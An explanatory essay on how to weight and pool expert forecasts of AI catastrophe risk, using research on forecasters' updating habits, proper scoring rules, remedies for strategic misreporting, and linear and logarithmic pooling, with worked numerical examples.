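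### Incentives on every side of the AI debate

An expert who becomes more alarmed about AI may gain a grant for safety research or influence with a worried minister. One who becomes less alarmed may gain a job at an AI company, investors, or influence with a minister who wants economic growth. Either may also gain press attention, since both changes make equally good stories. Experts who don't change their views can keep their funders and friends, and avoid having to explain why they no longer agree with a book they wrote.

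Everyone has some incentive, so pointing one out does little to show that a change of view is insincere. Suppose 100 experts would benefit from sounding more alarmed, and in a given year 20 of them sincerely become more alarmed while another five pretend to. A reader who dismisses all 25 because of the incentive will be wrong about 20.

The timing of a reversal is also ambiguous evidence of insincerity. Fritz gives the example of Kirsten Gillibrand, who had a perfect rating from the National Rifle Association as a member of the House of Representatives, but an F within about a year of moving to the Senate in 2009. She had a new electorate to please and was hearing from new people, and either could explain the change. It is similarly hard to tell why an AI researcher changes forecast after changing employer. The best evidence of insincerity would be a different forecast given in private, or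 plans that make no sense if the expert believes the public one.

Some experts may give misleading estimates with good intentions. Fildes and Goodwin found that a retailer's staff raised sales forecasts to a level demand would rarely exceed, so that shops would not run out of stock, but still called them forecasts. Similarly, an expert who thinks governments are too relaxed about AI could announce a risk estimate high enough to prompt caution, and one who fears panic could announce a low one.

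### How expert C could game the weights

Suppose an organisation weights the three hypothetical experts by update frequency, giving each expert one share of influence per distinct forecast. A has five shares, B has three and C has one. With A and B at 20% and C at 10%, the combined forecast is 18.9%.

C thinks the combined forecast is too high. Twice a month for a year, C announces a new forecast, alternating between 10.1% and 10%, without having learned anything new. C now has 25 of the 33 shares, or 76% of the weight, and the combined forecast falls to 12.4%.

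The other measures don't detect the trick. C's average update is 0.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for A, so a rule that also rewards small updates would favour C even more. C's excess movement is practically zero, at 0.000024. The organisation could ignore changes of less than one point, but C could then alternate between 10% and 11%, which still adds up to slightly less movement than A's record. Rewarding total movement would be worse, because B would have got about 99% of the original weight for going to 50% and back.

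Capping each expert at five shares works better, because C's trick then moves the combined forecast only to 16.2%. But B then has a reason to add two trivial updates, and once all three experts have five shares, the result is the plain average of 16.7%, which the organisation could have calculated without the revision records.

### Remedies

Registering forecasts on fixed dates would stop the simplest tricks. If a panel asks everyone once a quarter, C can make only four updates a year, and nobody can delay an update until it would make news. The register has to include all of an expert's forecasts under one identity. Otherwise, an expert could file 5% in one place and 50% in another, and later point to whichever looked better. An expert could still register a forecast they don't believe.

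A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, gives people a reason to report what they believe. For a yes-or-no question, the expected cost of misreporting is

2 × (announced probability − believed probability)²

Someone who believes 10% faces an expected scoring penalty of 0.32 for announcing 50%, but only 0.000002 for announcing 10.1%. Scoring therefore discourages large insincere changes but does almost nothing to discourage trivial ones. It also works only when a question resolves, so an expert could be honest about questions that resolve next year while saying whatever is useful about 2100.

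Prizes for coming first can undo the benefits of scoring forecasts. *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) shows that forecasters in a winner-take-all contest make their forecasts too different from each other. Suppose everyone in a contest believes that an event is 20% likely. If the others all report 20%, a forecaster who does the same ties with them. One who reports 0% has an 80% chance of winning outright, because the event probably won't happen, despite having a worse expected Brier score (0.40 compared with 0.32). Rewarding forecasters for their own average score over many questions is safer than rewarding them for coming first.

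Bets make insincerity expensive, but they work badly for catastrophes because the winner may not be alive to collect. A worried expert can get around this by taking $100 now and repaying more after an agreed date if the world survives. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the risk at 10% would break even by repaying about $111, and someone who puts it at 1% by repaying about $101. Over several decades, ordinary interest would be much larger than that difference. Bets on what AI will be able to do next year are more practical, but an expert who earns a living from attention may value the publicity more than the money lost on a bet.

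Marinovic et al. (2013) analyse forecasters who care about their reputation, about being the most accurate, or about pushing a biased view. Eliciting forecasts privately removes the audience, which mainly helps with concern for reputation. Experts can still push their view on an anonymous panel. Suppose two members say 10% and a third believes 20%. If the panel publishes the average, the third member can bring it to 20% by saying 40%. Publishing the median would prevent this, since it stays at 10% whether the third member says 20% or 40%. Outsiders also cannot judge individual records when forecasts are private, so someone they trust would have to keep the names and calculate the weights. Experts may also give the panel the number they have already published, to save effort or in case of a leak.

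Experts can also say in advance what would change their minds, as both sides did in the adversarial collaboration. This makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards, which people do easily. Fildes and Goodwin retell a story that on the day American forces captured Saddam Hussein, Bloomberg News used the capture to explain a rise in US government bond prices and then, half an hour later, a fall. Keeping such records takes discipline. In a survey by the same researchers, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons for adjusting forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

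Stating conditions in advance may protect honest experts too. SPSP, a society of social psychologists, advises that people who contradict themselves look less hypocritical when the contradiction is less surprising. The conditions can still be a sham if the expert picks an event that is sure to happen, or words it so loosely that almost anything would count, so an opponent should help choose them. If C can't name anything that would raise the estimate to 20%, a reader can give less weight to C's repeated estimate of 10% without deciding whether C is stubborn or protecting a reputation.

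## Turning the record into a weight

After assembling an expert's forecast stream and checking it for overcorrection and strategic changes, a reader still has to decide how much weight to give the latest forecast. That depends partly on what else the reader knows about the expert, because a sign of skill that is useful by itself may add little when better signs are available.

### Updating habits and other signs of skill

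Atanasov and Himmelstein (*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, 2023) compared more than 20 possible signs of skill among the 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters whose updating Atanasov and colleagues had studied. When a sign came from the forecasts, they again measured it on half of each person's questions and measured accuracy on the other half. The table shows each sign's correlation with error, so a positive number means people who scored higher on that measure were less accurate.

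| Measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Past error | 0.74 |
| Distance from the consensus, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Distance from the consensus, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Update magnitude | 0.45 |
| Update frequency | −0.32 |
| Excess movement | 0.30 |
| Fluid intelligence | −0.27 |
| Political knowledge | −0.10 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy is the best guide to future accuracy, but both updating habits were better guides than tests of intelligence or knowledge. Excess movement was a weaker guide than the size of updates. The researchers counted the final jump to 0% or 100% when a question resolved, so nobody can yet calculate their measure of excess movement for a question about 2100. When they treated too little movement as equally bad as too much, the correlation fell to 0.23, which suggests that moving too little did less harm.

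Credentials were almost no help in predicting accuracy, as having an advanced degree had a correlation of only 0.01 with error. Atanasov and Himmelstein also review Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts, in which those who more often advised officials and appeared in the media tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. The press mostly quotes prominent people, so readers who follow the AI debate through it may be hearing from the more overconfident experts.

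Several of these measures overlap, so the researchers put them into a single model. They used LASSO, a kind of regression that gives a measure a coefficient of zero unless it improves predictions enough to justify including it. They ran the model twice, swapping the two halves of the questions. One version left out everything that depends on resolved questions, as a reader judging forecasts of AI catastrophe has to. These measures survived:

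| Measure | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of first forecast from the consensus | 0.137 | 0.098 |
| Distance of first forecast from 50% | −0.060 | −0.042 |
| Update frequency | −0.031 | −0.033 |
| Update magnitude | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| Fluid intelligence | −0.004 | −0.012 |

Update magnitude had a coefficient close to zero in the first run, probably because it correlates at about 0.6 with distance from the consensus. Someone who starts far from everyone else often has further to move. When the researchers added past accuracy to the model, magnitude kept a small coefficient of about 0.015, and frequency remained in the model in only one of the two runs. The coefficient for magnitude may be too high, because this time they measured magnitude on the same questions as accuracy.

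### When the consensus is in dispute

Distance from the consensus can stand in for accuracy because a crowd's combined forecast is usually closer to the truth than most of its members are. The score is the Brier score with the consensus in place of the outcome:

distance score = 2 × (forecast − consensus)²

*The Wisdom of Many in Few* tested scores of this kind in an experiment where everyone forecast the same events on the same dates, so nobody could gain by answering later. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, 175 people forecast 11 events five times each, three weeks apart. Their distance from the consensus on some events correlated at 0.44 with their error on others.

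The method relies on the consensus not being systematically too high or too low, which is what experts on AI catastrophe disagree about. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 0.4%. If the reader takes the superforecasters' median of 0.38% from the 2022 tournament as the consensus, the first forecaster's distance score is 0.077 and the second's is almost zero. If the reader takes the concerned group's 25% from the adversarial collaboration, the scores are 0.005 and 0.121. Which forecaster looks skilled therefore depends on which crowd the reader chooses. Mixing the crowds doesn't help much, because the result depends on how many people the reader includes from each.

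Atanasov and Himmelstein predict that closeness to the consensus would be the most valuable sign of skill in a tournament on existential risk, ahead of updating habits. That seems too optimistic for questions about AI. They warn that the method may miss accurate forecasters with unusual views, which could happen even on short-term questions. In 2022, both superforecasters and experts gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching the Mathematical Olympiad's gold-medal standard by July 2025. Judged by closeness to the consensus, someone who said 50% would have looked like one of the worst forecasters until the result came in.

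The finding about confident first forecasts doesn't transfer well either. When everyone thinks an event unlikely, the forecast furthest from 50% is the lowest one, so a reader who gave confident forecasts more weight would favour 0.4% over 20% without learning anything about either forecaster. Confidence may have predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project partly because nearly three-quarters of its questions ended with the status quo intact.

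### Short track records, tests and written explanations

A track record can become useful well before it reaches a hundred questions. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a follow-up tournament that IARPA ran in 2018 and 2019, tests of intelligence, thinking style and knowledge helped to predict accuracy at the start, but past performance was more informative once about 20 questions had resolved. Among the first season's volunteers, the most informative part of past performance was initially the number of forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they returned to a question. In the second season, the organisers paid people to attend regular sessions, and past accuracy was the better predictor from the beginning. Frequent updating is probably weaker evidence of skill when someone else sets the schedule, so an expert who answers a quarterly survey should get little credit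 for updating quarterly.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, though another description of the research puts the figure at just over 60%. The test includes real forecasts, which take a month or more to resolve. In these, people give five increasing values for an uncertain quantity to show how likely they think different outcomes are, as Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues explain in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*. The reasoning tasks, which include continuing a pattern and revising a probability, can be scored immediately but explain only about 40% of the variance. A funder choosing advisers on AI could reasonably ask them to take such a test.

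Experts on AI risk often publish their reasons too. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model check 55,463 written explanations from the Good Judgment Project for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as extreme confidence and attention to timing. They combined the results into one score per forecaster. The score's correlation with accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.57 for small updates and 0.70 for accuracy in the previous season. The score also predicted accuracy fairly well in a later study with different people and questions.

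In the original tournament, human ratings of individual explanations had a correlation of 0.07 with forecast accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the model's score. Human ratings did slightly better than the model in the later study. The tournament's raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length had almost no relation to accuracy. Readers who trust a report on AI risk more because it is long may be making the same mistake.

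The explanation score, the proficiency test and distance from the consensus all identify weak forecasters more reliably than they identify the best ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein did not test whether updating habits share this pattern. If they do, a reader has more reason to give less weight to the views of someone with a very bad record than to give extra weight to the views of someone with a very good one.

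### A rule that favoured frequent updaters

Researchers have already used updating habits to weight forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a rule that keeps the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question and gives more weight to people who have updated more often on it. It then extremises the combined forecast, which means pushing it away from 50%. For a yes-or-no question, the usual formula is

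final odds = (combined odds)^1.5

A combined forecast of 70% becomes 78% because each person has only part of the available information. If several people reach 70% for different reasons, their evidence together probably justifies a higher number.

Favouring recent forecasts also makes sense for AI risk, and frequent updaters often have recent forecasts. But extremising would turn a 10% chance of catastrophe into 3.6%, even if the experts had all read the same papers and had little separate evidence to combine. Experts who knew that frequent updating earned extra weight could also make trivial updates to get it.

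### Linear and logarithmic pools

The reader also has to choose how to combine the weighted forecasts. A linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities. For two forecasts p and q, with weights w and 1 − w,

linear pool = w × p + (1 − w) × q

A logarithmic pool averages the log-odds and turns the result back into a probability, which is the same as calculating

pooled odds = (odds of p)^w × (odds of q)^(1 − w)

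With equal weights, the linear pool for the earlier forecasters at 0.4% and 20% is 10.2%. For the logarithmic pool, their odds are about 0.004 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.001. The square root gives pooled odds of 0.032, or a probability of about 3.1%.

Suppose that on other questions the 20% forecaster usually moves by 10 percentage points at a time and the 0.4% forecaster by 31. In the data of Atanasov and colleagues, these step sizes are one standard deviation below and above the average, and they correspond to predicted Brier scores of 0.33 and 0.39. If the reader makes each weight inversely proportional to the predicted score, the 20% forecaster gets 0.39 / (0.33 + 0.39), or 54%, and the 0.4% forecaster gets 46%. The table also shows the weights if their updating habits are swapped.

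| Weight on the 20% forecaster | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 11.0% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 10.2% | 3.1% |
| 46% | 9.4% | 2.6% |

Reweighting moves the result by less than one percentage point in either pool. Switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool cuts the result by about two-thirds. To get 10.2% from the logarithmic pool, the reader would have to give the 20% forecaster 81% of the weight.

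The weights of 54% and 46% are only illustrative. Part of every Brier score comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid. If chance contributed 0.25 to each score here, the remaining errors would be 0.08 and 0.14, the weights would be 64% and 36%, and the pools would give 12.9% and 5.3%. Nobody knows the right amount to subtract. On the other hand, the predicted scores come from long records on political questions, so a reader with a short record on AI should stay closer to equal weights.

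Which pool is better depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose there are two incompatible theories of how advanced AI will behave, and each expert has correctly worked out the risk under one of them. If the theories are equally likely to be true, the overall risk is the plain average, 10.2%. The logarithmic pool makes more sense if both experts are judging the strength of the same evidence and make errors in either direction. It also gives the same result whether the reader updates the forecasts before or after pooling them. If a finding triples both experts' odds, the pooled odds triple in either case. With the linear pool, the same finding gives 22.0% if the reader updates before averaging and 25.4% if the reader averages first.

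Careless numbers can distort both pools. If the lower forecaster says one in a million instead of 0.4%, the linear pool hardly changes, but the logarithmic pool falls from 3.1% to 0.05%. In an equally weighted linear pool, a careless forecast of 60% keeps the result at 30% or more, whatever the other forecaster says.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Expert A's 20% already includes the evidence that raised it from 10%, so the rise is not a further reason to expect a catastrophe. The rise multiplied A's odds by 2.25, and a reader who multiplied them by 2.25 again, reaching 36%, would count the same evidence twice. The history may still help the reader decide how far to trust the 20%. If A updates too slowly, the forecast should already be higher, but the reader would need evidence of that from other questions, because one run of four rises isn't enough to show it.

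This mistake is easy to make when the reader has followed the same news as the expert. Suppose the reader also started at 10%, moved to 20% after seeing a worrying test result, and then learned that A had done the same because of the same result. A's agreement is some reassurance that the reader interpreted the result sensibly, but it doesn't add a second result.

The error can become very large with more experts. If ten experts go from 10% to 20% after one result, a reader who treats their changes as independent evidence will multiply the odds by 2.25 ten times and reach 99.7%. If the experts all interpreted that result correctly and have no other new evidence, the answer is still 20%.

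Averaging the ten forecasts avoids this, but a repeated opinion can still get too much weight. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make identical forecasts while the last makes a very different one. The last may know something useful that the 19, who may all be repeating the same information, do not. If the 19 say 20% and the other says 5%, the average is 19.25%, but it would be 12.5% if the 19 counted as one forecast.

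The right answer is often somewhere in between, because experts who rely on the same result may still have judged its meaning separately. A standard formula estimates how many independent experts a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth about 1.8 independent ones. On questions that have resolved, researchers can also calculate a contribution score, which is the change in the crowd's accuracy when they leave one person out. Neither calculation is possible yet for AI catastrophe, because nobody knows the experts' errors. What a reader can do is ask each expert what caused their latest change and group those who name the same cause.

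### Whether a change of mind should count for or against an expert

The main reason to raise an expert's weight is update frequency, which was the best predictor of the accuracy of people's last forecasts. Someone who has revised a public estimate has also shown that something can change it. But a reader can get much of the benefit of frequent updating by asking every expert for a current forecast.

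Large updates are mainly a sign of a bad first forecast, which the expert has already abandoned, so their link to error is a limited reason to lower the expert's weight. Penalizing them would also discourage people from admitting that an early number was careless. A penalty makes more sense when a large change fails the checks for overcorrection, because the reader then has a reason to doubt the new number too.

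There are good reasons to ignore the record. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to people's estimates of AI risk, so giving more weight to accurate forecasters would barely favour either side. Equal weights can also be hard to improve on. Karvetski and colleagues took the first 30 forecasts on each question and tested keeping only the 10 or 20 that ranked best on various signs of skill. Selecting people by past accuracy or explanation score gave the clearest gains, but the selection rules improved the median less often than the mean, because the median already limits the effect of extreme forecasts.

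Even so, ignoring the record probably loses useful information. In both seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, weighting people by predicted skill made the crowd more accurate, and fairly crude measures of skill gave most of the benefit. Skill can also carry over to longer-term questions. In Tetlock's study, as Atanasov and Himmelstein report, experts' calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with their calibration on long-term ones. Those were political questions whose outcomes Tetlock could check, so the result only modestly supports weighting forecasts about 2100. A small adjustment seems reasonable, provided the reader shows how little evidence supports it.

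### A weighting procedure

The following procedure is a suggestion that nobody has tested on AI forecasts.

1. Ask every expert for a current forecast on the same question, and group those who rely on the same evidence.
2. Start with equal weights. If the experts have accuracy records on 20 or more resolved questions, use those first, because updating habits will then add little.
3. Otherwise, calculate a provisional multiplier for each expert by dividing 0.36, the average forecaster's predicted Brier score, by the score predicted from the expert's update magnitude. Treat anyone more than one standard deviation from the average as if they were exactly one away. Use a multiplier of 1 for an expert who has never updated or whose large changes had good reasons.
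4. Shrink the adjustment with the formula: final multiplier = 1 + k × (provisional multiplier − 1). The fraction k should be small if the record is short or the tournament results may not transfer.
5. Combine the forecasts with both pools, with and without the adjustment, and report all the results. Then try much larger changes in the weights to see whether any decision depends on them.

For a short record, the reliability figures give a rough value for k. Update magnitude had a reliability of 0.79 over about 21 questions and an estimated 0.15 over one, so the reader should keep about a fifth (0.15 / 0.79) of the adjustment for an expert with only one forecast stream, and about three-fifths for an expert with five. The reader should discount old records further. Atanasov and Himmelstein note that forecasters' accuracy correlated at only about 0.45 between seasons, compared with 0.74 between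 random halves of their questions.

We can't calculate how well the tournament results transfer to AI catastrophe. Keeping half the adjustment is generous, and a reader could defend keeping none. If we keep half, k is about 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, with one stream per expert.

For the three hypothetical experts, A's small steps give a predicted score of 0.33 and a provisional multiplier of 1.09. B's large steps give 0.39 and 0.92 if the reader doesn't know B's reasons. C has no updates, so C's multiplier is 1. All three forecasts are current, so the procedure makes no adjustment for frequency. After shrinkage the multipliers are 1.009, 0.992 and 1, which give A 33.6% of the weight, B 33.1% and C 33.3%.

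| Weights | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| Adjusted for updating | 16.7% | 16.0% |
| C counts half as much as A or B | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| C counts twice as much as A or B | 15.0% | 14.3% |

The adjustment makes no visible difference. A and B both say 20%, so moving weight between them can't change the result. The result depends only on C's share of the weight, and C's record gives little reason to halve or double that share.

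Even when B was at 50% and the weights could have mattered more, adjusting them would have made little difference. Suppose A was then at 15% and C at 10%. The linear pool gives 25.0% with equal weights and 24.9% with adjusted ones, or 24.1% if the adjustment is made without any shrinkage. The logarithmic pool gives 21.2%, and the median is 15%.

Checking B's reasons could have changed the average more than 100 times as much as adjusting B's weight. If B had jumped to 50% because of a benchmark score that justified only 18%, a reader who noticed this and used 18% instead would have got an average of 14.3%.
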